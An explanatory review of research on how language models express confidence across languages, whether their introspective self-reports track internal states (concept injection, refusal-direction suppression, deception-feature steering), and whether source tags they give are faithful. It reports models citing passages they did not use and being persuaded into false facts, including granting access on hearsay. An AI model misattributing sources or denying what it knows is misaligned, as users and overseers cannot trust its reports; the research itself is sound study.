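Researchers tested GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024, on 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models seldom express certainty or doubt unprompted, so each prompt included ten sample answers, five with expressions of certainty and five with expressions of doubt. Native speakers had suggested these expressions, and other speakers rated how certain the ones the models used sounded. In GPT-4o's answers, 59 percent of the Japanese expressions were weakeners, while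 80 percent of the Mandarin ones were strengtheners.

The models received an equal mix of certainty and doubt in every language, so the difference comes from how they responded to it. The difference matches linguists' finding that people hedge more in Japanese than in English. But these percentages don't measure how often GPT-4o hedges in ordinary use. Each language also had different raters, and the Mandarin raters agreed with one another least.

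GPT-4o was more often correct when it used a strengthener. It was wrong on about 19 percent of the English questions overall, but on only 11.3 percent of those it answered with a strengthener. In Japanese, the figures were 23 and 14.9 percent. The error rate for answers with a strengthener was therefore about 8 points below the overall rate in both languages, and it was higher in Japanese mostly because the model was less accurate in Japanese overall. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but its strengtheners were no better a sign that an answer was correct.

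To study readers, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw hard geography questions in English and in the other language, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", with only the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". They had to choose between relying on the AI and looking up the answer themselves. Multiplying the share of strengtheners that people relied on by the share that came with a wrong answer gives a rough risk of being misled by one:

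| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on a strengthener | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| GPT-4o is wrong when it uses one | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |

Multiplying readers' trust by the model's error rate gives a risk of 0.6634 × 0.1126 = 0.0747 for English and 0.7891 × 0.1485 = 0.1172 for Japanese. The Japanese risk is 1.57 times the English one. Readers' trust is 1.19 times as high in Japanese and the model's error rate is 1.32 times as high, so the error rate accounts for more of the difference.

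This measure gives the risk once the model has used a strengthener, but doesn't account for how often it uses one. In English, strengtheners made up 42 percent of GPT-4o's markers, so about 3.1 percent of its answers would mislead someone in this way. In Japanese, they made up at most 41 percent, so the total would be at most 4.8 percent. If their share were below about 27 percent, the Japanese total would be lower than the English one. The figures therefore don't show that Japanese users are misled more often overall. The exam questions and the geography questions also differed, and people who see a complete answer may notice that it's wrong.

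The same people were more likely to rely on an answer with a weakener when it was in Japanese than when it was in English. This makes sense if Japanese speakers hedge out of habit or politeness, because readers then learn to ignore the hedge. So a model that hedges more isn't necessarily better calibrated from the reader's point of view. If it adds "I think" to every answer, the phrase can't help readers tell reliable answers from unreliable ones.

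A model's habit of hedging does not have to come from the grammar of its language, since one model hedges constantly in Japanese and another almost never does. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) counts expressions of uncertainty in small models without chat training. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia used them in less than 1 percent of their answers, since encyclopedias seldom hedge. A model trained on classical Chinese texts hedged more on familiar material (8.3 percent) than on unfamiliar material (3.5 percent), the opposite of what a reader would want. These tests used only a few dozen questions, but the results are consistent with the idea that a model hedges where its training text does.

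A compulsory evidential is even more routine than a Japanese hedge, since Turkish readers encounter *-mIş* in ordinary news and gossip. In the experiment on trusted and untrusted sources, readers could infer very little about the source from the suffix. To find out whether it helps with confidence, a researcher would need to measure both the model's accuracy and how much Turkish readers rely on its answers. Suppose a model's answers are right 85 percent of the time with *-DI* and 70 percent of the time with *-mIş*. The suffix would distinguish more reliable answers from less reliable ones, but it would protect only readers who check the *-mIş* answers more often.

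## Checking reported inner states against the model's internals

Researchers have no correct answer to compare with a claim such as "Something about this request makes me uneasy," so several groups alter a model's activations and see whether its reports change too.

### What makes a report introspective

A model that writes "I notice a sense of loudness" may be imitating human writing, drawing a conclusion from its own earlier text, or responding to a pattern in its activations, and a reader can't tell which from the wording.

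To separate these cases, Comșa and Shanahan require that the state cause the report. This requirement fits the view of some philosophers that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's. Some researchers find it too lenient. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a 2026 paper on how self-reports emerge in training, describes their objection that a causal link is not enough unless the model also has access to itself that others lack.

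Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, uses a stricter definition of introspective awareness in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The report must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state before it reports it. Suppose researchers push a model toward the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may write "I am thinking about" simply because that suits the question, and then write "love" because of the push. The report is accurate and the state caused it, but the model had no earlier representation of its own state. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence on this last requirement.

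A Gemini model running at low temperature inferred that setting from its own replies. This counts as introspection by Comșa and Shanahan's standard but not by Lindsey's. Turkish *-mIş* would suit the model's report, but the Tariana nonvisual evidential would require the kind of internal link that Lindsey looks for.

### Concept injection

Lindsey's main method has four steps:

1. **Find a pattern.** The researcher writes "Tell me about bread" and records the model's activations just before it answers. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a vector, a list of numbers that represents bread in particular.
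2. **Insert it.** In a new conversation, the researcher adds this vector to the activations at one layer of the model. If *h* is the original activation and *v* the vector, the new activation is *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength.
3. **Ask.** The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. **Compare.** The researcher asks the same question without an injection and counts how often the model still claims to detect something.

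The text is identical with and without the injection, so a difference in the answers must come from the activations. The model also has to report the injection before it mentions bread, since otherwise it could notice the word in its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when the injection came two thirds of the way through its layers. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. The injections didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Random vectors worked much less well, and the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials even at a higher strength.

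Some answers also described the injected pattern as overly intense or as an emotional experience. The experiment supports only the detection and naming of the concept, and Lindsey warns that the model may have made up the rest. Experiencer constructions are most likely to appear in the unsupported part. If a model correctly detected an injection and then wrote in German *mir ist dabei unwohl* ("it makes me uneasy"), the detection would not be evidence of the unease.

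Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on evidential grammar. The researchers put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Claude usually called it an accident. When they also injected a vector representing "bread" into the activations before the word, Claude was more likely to accept the word as intentional and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread.

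Turkish has two ways to describe such a slip:

- *Ekmek de-di-m* (bread say-PAST-I), "I said 'bread'"
- *Ekmek de-miş-im* (bread say-INDIRECT-I), "It seems I said 'bread'"

If the injection made a Turkish-speaking model switch from *demişim* to *dedim*, its choice of suffix would depend on its earlier activations, because the visible text stays the same. Nobody seems to have tried this.

### Repeats on other models

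Several groups repeated the main experiment on open models in 2026. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two very large models with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mostly used Gemma-3-27B, the model that did best in the Turkish experiment on trusted and untrusted sources.

| Model | Detections | False alarms |
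|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9%, depending on layer | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7%, depending on layer | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma-3-27B, chat version | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B, base version | About 40% | 42.3% |

The Claude figure includes only trials in which the model also named the right concept, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Qwen had only 30 untouched runs, so its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 10 percent.

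The base version of Gemma claims to detect something about 40 percent of the time whether or not there is an injection, so its claims don't indicate whether one occurred. In another model, OLMo, Macar and colleagues traced the ability to detect injections to a stage of training in which the model is trained to prefer the better of two answers. Before that stage, OLMo claimed detection less often with an injection than without one.

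Suppressing the internal direction associated with refusal raised Gemma's detection rate by 53 points, so differences in refusal training between languages could distort this test too. No published study seems to have repeated the experiment in a language other than English.

Even in English, the wording of the question affects the results. Macar and colleagues kept the injection the same and tried seven prompts. Results changed little when the prompt offered the model another topic to talk about or told it to be skeptical. Describing injections as ideas "on the tip of your tongue" lowered detections and raised false alarms. A rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen3-235B. In Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues' *Latent Introspection* (2026), background text about introspection lowered one Llama model's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent but raised a Qwen model's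 accuracy. A grammatical construction that helps one model might therefore hurt another.

### A thought or just something odd?

Models seem to detect that something is unusual more reliably than they identify what it is. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection doesn't depend on the content of the injection, and that the model often fills in the content afterwards.

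The researchers also asked questions that should always get a "no". When they injected a concept and asked whether some other model had received an injection, the answer at many layers was "yes" about as often as when they asked about the model itself. At one of the better layers, Qwen's answer was "yes" 29 percent of the time when asked whether it had hands it could feel, and 16.3 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than for the real injection question, so a general tendency to answer "yes" does not fully explain the answers to that question. But injection does make some false claims of experience more common, and a study of experiencer grammar would have to measure that increase too.

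Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition that used a prompt instruction such as "You are obsessed with X" to push the model toward a concept without directly changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection here too. When given three possible answers, "no intervention", "a change to the text" and "a change to the activations", neither model could reliably tell the two interventions apart.

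To choose correctly between a reported evidential and one for inner experience, a model would have to make the same distinction between what someone wrote in the prompt and what arose in some other way.

Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access would not be enough for introspection. They want evidence that the model represents its own states as states. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number crossed a threshold would have privileged access, but few people would call that introspection. Their condition is reasonable for a strong claim of self-awareness, though a user who only wants an accurate warning might need only the simple rule.

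*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) controls for the possibility that the model infers the answer from the text by keeping the visible text the same and varying where in it the injection falls. Gemma-3-12B identified the right position 84 percent of the time for one group of concepts, but only 18 percent for another. The first result is hard to explain unless the model has some access to its activations, but the second shows that this access is limited.

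In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, models hardly ever reported an induced "pain" state when asked ordinary questions, but researchers could still read the state from the activations at the point where the answer formed. After training, a model could name it without error. It would be worth testing whether the wording affects the reports by comparing German *Tut dir etwas weh?* (hurts to-you something), which has a dative experiencer, with *Hast du Schmerzen?* ("Are you in pain?"), provided that researchers also ask both questions when there is no pain state.

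### Asking a model why it chose a marker

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) gives a reason to distrust a model's own explanation of why it wrote *-mIş*. The study compared 21 open models' answers about English sentences with the probabilities the same models assigned to those sentences.

For a pair of sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂, a model's direct preference is

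log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂).

The model's stated preference comes from its answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If the model consults its own knowledge, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than those of another model. But any two models that differ a lot will show this pattern. Song and colleagues therefore included nearly identical models, such as copies trained in the same way from different random starting points.

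The models predicted themselves no better than they predicted nearly identical models. The correlations between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. The models usually picked the grammatical sentence by either method, so misunderstanding the questions does not explain these results. Song and colleagues found the same lack of self-access in a second experiment, in which the models chose the next word of a text.

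If this holds for Turkish, the explanation "I used *-mIş* because I inferred the fee" may only repeat the rule for *-mIş* found in grammar books, and any model that has learned that rule could give it. A researcher could record the difference between the model's probabilities for *-DI* and *-mIş* in each sentence, ask the model which suffix it would use and why, and check whether its answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model.

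Song and colleagues tested judgments about English grammar, not explanations of a model's own earlier choices, and newer models may do better. Still, a model's ability to choose a suffix may develop separately from its ability to explain the choice. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* reports that during training, faithful self-reports lagged far behind good decisions and then appeared suddenly. Deleting the contract and asking again is safer than relying on the model's explanation.

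### Claims and denials of experience

Claims to have experiences are harder to test, because researchers can't inject an experience and know that they have succeeded. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg and colleagues recorded such claims in 66 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the model. These results seem to contradict the denials that Kaiser and Enderby got, but the two studies used different models, prompts and methods.

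| | Berg and colleagues | Kaiser and Enderby |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT, Claude and Gemini | Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS |
| Preparation | Instruction to keep focusing on "any focus itself" | None in the main test |
| Question | Open, about what the experience is, "if anything" | Yes or no, such as "Is it true that you are conscious?" |
| Measure | Another model judges the reply | Probability of "Yes" |
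| Internal check | Changing features linked to deception and role-play | Classifiers trained to recognize true answers |

The questions also differ in grammar. Berg and colleagues left out the word "you", hoping to avoid the models' trained denials, so their question names no experiencer. The impersonal wording can't explain the result by itself, because six of the seven models never claimed an experience when they got the question without the preparation. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, claimed one every time when it got the question alone, and in 82 percent of trials after writing about Roman history. For that model, the wording of the question may matter more than the instruction to focus.

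Kaiser and Enderby also tried a prompt like Berg and colleagues'. The table gives the average probability of "Yes" before and after the switch to this prompt, along with a classifier's estimate of whether "Yes" is the true answer, based on the model's activations.

| Model | "Yes" about itself | "Yes" about humans | Classifier, about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.11 → 0.05 |
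| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22 → 0.45 | 0.96 → 0.62 | 0.20 → 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 → 0.16 | 0.87 → 0.85 | 0.15 → 0.27 |

The self-referential prompt made all three models more likely to claim experiences, as in Berg and colleagues' study. But it also made Qwen and Llama much less sure that humans are conscious, which suggests that part of the change was general confusion. The classifier's estimate barely changed for Llama and fell for Qwen. Kaiser and Enderby add that much of the increase in these claims to experience came from a few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states.

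Their classifiers learned from questions with known answers, including some that the researchers had told the model to answer falsely. One type worked well. For instance, when a model denied knowing about fraud or hacking, this type classified the denial as untrue. Two other types were less reliable and tended to match whatever the model said, so the conclusion rests mainly on the first. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only that the model treats "I am conscious" as false, and the model could be wrong.

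When Berg and colleagues weakened internal features associated with deception and role-play in a Llama model, it claimed to be conscious nearly 100 percent of the time. Strengthening the features sharply reduced these claims. This may mean that the model's usual denials are a kind of role-play. Kaiser and Enderby suggest instead that weakening the features may change what the model believes rather than how honestly it reports its beliefs. Running their classifier while changing the features would help decide between these explanations.

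Kaiser and Enderby also found that when they asked models about senses such as hearing and touch, the models' written reasoning often interpreted "you" as the user. Japanese questions such as *samui?* leave out "you" altogether, so a model could easily misread them in the same way. In any language, researchers should check that the model interpreted the question as being about itself before they count a "yes" as a self-report.

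### Ratings from 0 to 9

Asking a model to rate its state as a number can change that state, though it seems to avoid some of these problems. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied ratings of happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each state, they trained a probe, a simple measure computed from the model's activations, and tracked it through 100 conversations per model. After each reply, they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9 and compared it with the probe's values before and after the question.

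Ratings and probe readings were positively and significantly related in only some cases. In those cases, the probe readings explained an average of 2.0 percent of the variation in the ratings when taken before the rating question, and 13.6 percent when taken after it. The rating question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far, so the shift doesn't come from asking about feelings.

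The ratings were partly connected to the models' internals. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But a rating was most strongly related to its own probe in only 9 of the 32, and guessing among the four probes would give 8. A finer comparison found that ratings were slightly more strongly related to their own probes than to the others. Larger models within the range tested did no better on this point. All the conversations were in English.

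German would allow a neat follow-up, because it has two ways to ask about boredom with the same root:

- *Wie langweilig ist dir?* (how boring is to-you), "How bored are you?"
- *Wie gelangweilt bist du?* (how bored are you), "How bored are you?"

If the dative question produced lower ratings, it might have changed only how the state was reported, or it might have changed the state itself. Taking a probe reading before and after each question would help distinguish the two. A question would be better if its ratings agreed more closely with the probe reading taken before it was asked.

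### Adding a grammar condition

Concept injection suits a test of grammar because researchers can keep the model's state fixed while they change the question. They could inject the vector while the model reads a standard introduction in German, stop the injection, and then ask one of two questions:

- *Bemerkst du einen eingefügten Gedanken?*, "Do you notice an inserted thought?"
- *Fällt dir ein eingefügter Gedanke auf?* (falls to-you an inserted thought up), "Does an inserted thought strike you?"

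These language models process text from left to right, so the activations for the introduction are identical whichever question follows. Work by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues suggests that a model can still detect an injection after it has stopped. In Turkish, the question could stay the same while the permitted answers change. The model would choose between *eklendi* ("was inserted") and *eklenmedi* ("was not inserted") in one group of trials, and between *eklenmiş* and *eklenmemiş*, which add the sense of "apparently", in the other.

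Here is an invented result for the German questions, with 100 injections and 100 untouched runs for each:

| | *Bemerkst du* | *Fällt dir auf* |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" with an injection | 20 | 35 |
| "Yes" without an injection | 0 | 18 |
| Difference | 20 | 17 |
| Share of "yes" answers that are right | 20 of 20 | 35 of 53 |

With the dative, the model says "yes" more often in both conditions, so the increase in the first row doesn't show that the dative helps the model notice its own states. The net signal fell from 20 points to 17, but this change has a 95 percent margin of about 14 points either way and could easily be chance. The answers are less useful, though, because a "yes" was always right with the first question and is right only two thirds of the time with the second.

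Signal detection theory, which *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) applies to self-reports, offers another measure. It treats each answer as a noisy internal signal that either passes a threshold for "yes" or doesn't. The distance between the signals with and without an injection is

*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations. Because *z* is infinite for a rate of zero, a common correction adds half a "yes" and half a "no" to each count. This gives a *d′* of 1.75 for the first question and 0.52 for the second, a clear decline. The first value depends heavily on the zero, though. With three false alarms instead of none, it would be 0.98. It is best to report both measures and collect many more untouched runs.

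If the dative question had produced 35 detections and only 2 false alarms, the net signal would have risen by 13 points, with a margin of error of 12.5. That rise would only just be distinguishable from chance, so 100 trials are too few to detect anything but a large effect. Detection also varies greatly between concepts, so researchers should use several hundred concepts and ask both questions about each.

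The two German questions differ in verb as well as case, so researchers could control for rewording by adding a third question with another nominative verb, such as *Registrierst du* ("Do you register"). They could also use the same constructions to ask about another model or about having hands, which would show whether the dative simply encourages false claims. The design should also include the condition in which the prompt itself pushes the model toward a concept, especially for evidentials.

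Gemma-3-27B is a sensible first choice because researchers have already found an injection layer and strength that work for it. It is less suitable for the Turkish version, because it rarely used *-mIş* in its own writing, or for a Hindi one, because its chat version did poorly on Urdu dative experiencers. The false-alarm rate of zero was measured with English prompts, so the first step in any other language is to ask the question many times without injecting anything.

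## Prompting for source tags and non-agentive phrasing

Concept injection requires access to a model's activations, but most chatbot users can change only the prompt. An English prompt can still imitate some of evidential and experiencer grammar by telling the model to give a source for every claim, as Tariana requires, or to avoid sentences in which it chooses or wants things. No published experiment seems to have tested whether such prompts improve self-reports. However, several groups have studied how well models name the source of an answer, and their work gives some basis for judging the idea of requiring sources.

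### A prompt for source tags

The prompt could read:

> After every factual claim, add one tag for its source. Use PROMPT if you took the claim from text in this conversation, RECALLED if you knew it from training, INFERRED if you worked it out from other claims, and GUESSED if you have no particular basis for it. If a claim appears in the conversation and you also knew it from training, use the tag for the source you relied on.

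Suppose a tenant in Berlin uploads a rental contract and asks whether the deposit is too high. The answer might be:

> The contract sets the rent at 700 euros a month without utilities, and the deposit at 2,400 euros (PROMPT). German law limits a deposit to three months' rent without utilities (RECALLED). The limit here is therefore 2,100 euros, so the deposit is 300 euros too high (INFERRED). The landlord will probably refund the difference if you ask in writing (GUESSED).

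With the tags, the tenant can see to check the first claim against the contract, the second against the law, and the third by redoing the arithmetic. The tags roughly match the evidentials for these sources, except that GUESSED describes confidence more than source. But without GUESSED, a model would have to label a claim with no basis as recalled or inferred.

The last sentence of the prompt is the hardest to follow. A simpler rule would require PROMPT whenever the text states the claim, much as Tariana speakers prefer the visual evidential when they have several sources. Software could then check the tag by searching the text. But the tag would show only that the text supports the claim, not that the model got the claim from there. That difference may not matter to the tenant, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the model used the contract.

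### Checking a tag by its cause

To find out whether an answer depended on a document, a researcher can change the document and ask again:

1. Ask the question with the original document and record the answer and its tags.
2. Replace the relevant fact with a plausible false one everywhere in the document, and ask again in a new conversation.
3. If the answer changes to the false value, it depended on the document. If it keeps the old value, the model got it elsewhere.

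Suppose the contract also quotes the legal limit of three months' rent, and the researcher changes this to four. If the model still answers "three months" and tags it PROMPT, the tag is wrong.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) applied this test to citations, which are a kind of source tag. They gave six open models questions with retrieved passages in which they had changed a number or date. Depending on the model, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the answers the test could classify gave the original value, so they came from memory. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of these answers still had a citation, about the same share as answers that came from the passages. A standard tool for checking whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart.

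At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the original year in a title and appear to have remembered it. This roughly doubled the measured rate. Their largest model also kept the original date more often when the change was larger, in 8.5 percent of cases for shifts of 2 to 5 years and 17.6 percent for shifts of 120 to 200 years.

In about a quarter of its records, that model gave the edited value, stated the true one and objected that the source looked wrong. Smaller models hardly ever did this, and today's leading models may well do it more often. A researcher should count such answers separately, because "the contract says four months, but the law says three" is better than either value alone.

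Deleting the document is a weaker test than editing it if the model might already know the answer. One 7-billion-parameter model could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them. Under a deletion test, all 220 would have looked like answers from memory. Deletion works well for facts the model can't have learned in training, such as the rent in a private contract.

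A related method changes the name instead of the fact. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) compares a model's answers about a public figure with its answers when an invented name replaces the real one. If the answers match the known facts about the figure more often under the real name, the difference comes from memory. This method is suited to checking the RECALLED tag, and it can also show when a model has used the INFERRED tag for something it already knew.

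### Precision, recall and accuracy

Here is an invented result for 200 answers, of which 100 turn out to depend on the document:

| | Depends on the document | Does not depend on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged PROMPT | 85 | 25 | 110 |
| Another tag | 15 | 75 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Precision, the share of PROMPT tags that are correct, is 85 / 110 = 77 percent. Recall, the share of document-based answers that get the tag, is 85 / 100 = 85 percent. A model that tagged every answer PROMPT would have 50 percent precision and 100 percent recall, so these tags carry information.

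An even split is unusual, however. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, 84 to 99 percent of the classified answers came from the passages, so a model that always wrote PROMPT would have a precision of 84 to 99 percent without telling the sources apart. It is therefore important to report a third figure, the share of other answers that wrongly get the tag, which is 25 of 100 in the evenly split example.

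Suppose the same model gives 1,000 answers, of which 920 depend on a document. At the same rates, PROMPT appears on 782 of these and on 20 of the other 80, so its precision rises to 97.5 percent although the model is no better at naming its sources. The remaining 198 answers have other tags, but only 60 of them, or about 30 percent, came from elsewhere. If a user rechecked all 198, about 70 percent of the checks would be unnecessary.

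Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. If missing an answer from memory is *c* times as bad as raising a false alarm, Abbas and colleagues show that flagging answers pays only when

precision of the flags > 1 / (1 + *c*).

At 30 percent, *c* has to be more than about 2.3. A tenant about to sue a landlord could reasonably accept that value, but someone settling a bet probably wouldn't. Abbas and colleagues' detectors, which used the model's probabilities instead of tags, never exceeded 45 percent precision, so they weren't worth using when both kinds of error were equally bad.

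The tags might still help a user decide what to check, even when they misidentify sources. To find out, a researcher compares accuracy across tags:

| Tag | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPT | 110 | 99 | 90% |
| RECALLED | 45 | 36 | 80% |
| INFERRED | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| GUESSED | 15 | 6 | 40% |

Given these results, a user short of time should check the guesses first. If accuracy were about 80 percent for every tag, the tags would not help the user choose what to check, however well they identified sources. With only 15 guesses, the true accuracy for that tag could be anywhere from about 16 to 68 percent, so a real test needs more guesses.

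It also helps to split the first row by whether the tag is correct. Suppose 80 of the 85 correctly tagged answers are right (94 percent), but only 19 of the 25 wrongly tagged ones are (76 percent). Such a gap would not be surprising, since *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models make more errors when they answer from the wrong source. The user's trust in the PROMPT tag would then be least justified for the wrongly tagged answers.

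### Can models name their own sources?

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters received a one-sentence document, answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?" and then labeled the source of the answer as "context" or "knowledge". In nearly every condition, 92 to 100 percent of runs produced both the expected answer and the expected label. The exception was one model that often refused to answer after an irrelevant document.

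This is encouraging, but the task was very easy. The sentence either contained the answer or had nothing to do with it. For a sentence like "The capital of France is Paris", the expected report was "context", although the model could have answered without it and may not have used it.

The researchers then looked for what produces the report. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache. After the model had answered, they replaced the cached results for the document with those for another document. The report never changed, even though the model could quote the new document. Next, they replaced the cached results for the question and answer with those from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document. In every run that had originally given the expected answer and report, the report now matched the one from the run that supplied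 the copy.

So these models decide what to report using something left over from producing the answer, rather than by rereading the document. This is the kind of causal link that Comșa and Shanahan require. But Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether this trace records that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer. The two often coincide, but they differ when a model answers from memory and cites a passage anyway, which is when a user most needs the tag.

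The timing of the question may also matter. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models word pairs in which the second word was either supplied or left for the model to invent. When asked immediately who had produced the word, the models correctly identified all of their own words, which was easy because the word had just appeared. When asked only after a whole block of pairs, they correctly identified 48 percent of their own words and 66 percent of the supplied ones, where guessing would give 50 percent.

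Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 76 percent, so the models tended to say that a word had been supplied. Telling them after each judgment whether they were right brought both figures to about 57 percent without raising the overall average. For source tags, this bias is the harmful one because it leads a model to attribute its own inventions to the user. A prompt should therefore have the model tag each claim right after making it, rather than list its sources at the end of a long conversation.

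Developers can have software assign the tags instead of relying on the model to label its own claims. In *INDRA*, Akselrad and Proctor (2026) describe a tool built on Claude for searching the archives of tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical companies. It adds "DK", for domain knowledge, to claims from the model's training, "INT" to interpretations, and "PS" to passages written from a perspective that the user requested. A script without a language model adds "DK" to any claim that it can't find in the selected documents. The model can't override this check, but the check only shows whether the documents support a claim, not where the model got it. A claim that the model recalls from training gets no "DK" if it also appears in the documents. This rarely matters to historians who intend to cite the document.

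*Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) uses four categories close to those in the prompt above: the model's memory, retrieved text, inference and statements by the user. Software records which route produced each answer, and the category limits how firmly the system words it. Inferred answers, for example, always get a hedge. In a test with a very small model and 60 geography facts, taking the source into account lowered the rate of confident falsehoods from about 3 percent to 1.8 percent, less than the 2-point improvement Cochinescu had set as the goal.

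The hedges were also misleading. Answers with the milder of the two hedges were right 97 percent of the time, because most were simple inferences, such as which continent a country is in. Aikhenvald's warning that source and reliability are different applies here too. Treating INFERRED as a sign of doubt is unjustified without first measuring how often the inferences are wrong.

RECALLED remains the hardest tag to verify. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) trained models to cite the training document behind a recalled fact, which worked reasonably well on invented biographies. If a developer did the same with real text, RECALLED could point to a document that a user could read. A prompt can't add this ability, and a model that lacks it may invent a title.

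### Source wording in what the model reads

Another group of studies puts evidential phrases into the prompt and measures how the model responds. Because these studies vary the model's input rather than its descriptions of itself, they are not evidence about self-reports.

*Hearsay or Fact?* gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was. It then added a sentence that raised or lowered the statement's likelihood, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model setups, the estimate moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less with "Someone said that". For OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, the movement in the expected direction fell from 25.3 points to about 20.

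The models seem to give hearsay less weight, but unevenly. Their estimates also moved in the wrong direction more often with "Someone said that". In OLMo-2, an older model, reported sentences had almost no effect on the estimates when they made the statement more likely, but had their full effect when they made it less likely. Since nobody knows how far the estimates should have moved, we can't tell from the results which wording led to better judgments.

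In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) presented false facts to 16 open models in 19 ways. Appeals to authority, such as "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London", were more persuasive than average. Reports of a belief, such as "My brother believes", and weak statements with "might" were less persuasive than average. Hearsay ("I've heard that") did not differ reliably from the average. A child-directed tone was among the most persuasive ways, which suggests that the models respond to style as well as to the quality of a source.

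*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested nine hearsay wordings of the false claim that Alice is an administrator, including "reportedly" and "rumor has it that". Their effects on the models' decisions to grant access varied so much that the paper calls such markers an unreliable signal of uncertainty. This matters for source tags when an AI agent works from its own notes, because the agent may later take a claim it recorded with "reportedly" as fact. Developers who want an agent to treat tagged notes with caution need to test whether it does.

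An older technique asks the model to draw on a particular source. *According to* (2023) added instructions such as "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia". The measure was the QUIP-Score, the share of short character sequences in an answer that appear word for word in the chosen source. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) gives the usual length as 25 characters. In formula form,

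QUIP = sequences in the answer that also appear in the source / all sequences in the answer.

With ChatGPT, the instructions left the score about the same or raised it, and results on one set of questions improved by up to 6 percent. The instructions can make an answer more like Wikipedia, but the score doesn't measure whether the model can identify which sentences it took from there. A model could quote a sentence from an article exactly and still tag it INFERRED.

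### A prompt for non-agentive phrasing

The second prompt concerns how the model describes itself:

> When you describe yourself or how you produced an answer, do not use verbs that present you as choosing, wanting, trying or deciding. Do not replace them with words for feelings. State the evidence and what remains uncertain. If you ran a command or used a tool, say so plainly with "I".

Without this prompt, a chatbot might tell the tenant, "I decided to take a close look at clause 7 because I want you to be protected." With it, the answer might be:

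> Clause 7 lets the landlord keep part of the deposit for "general wear". Clause 12 excludes normal wear, so the two clauses conflict. This reading rests on the contract alone. I did not search for court decisions.

The ban on mentioning feelings keeps the model from replacing "I decided" with "clause 7 makes me uneasy", and the exception for tools lets readers see which actions the model took.

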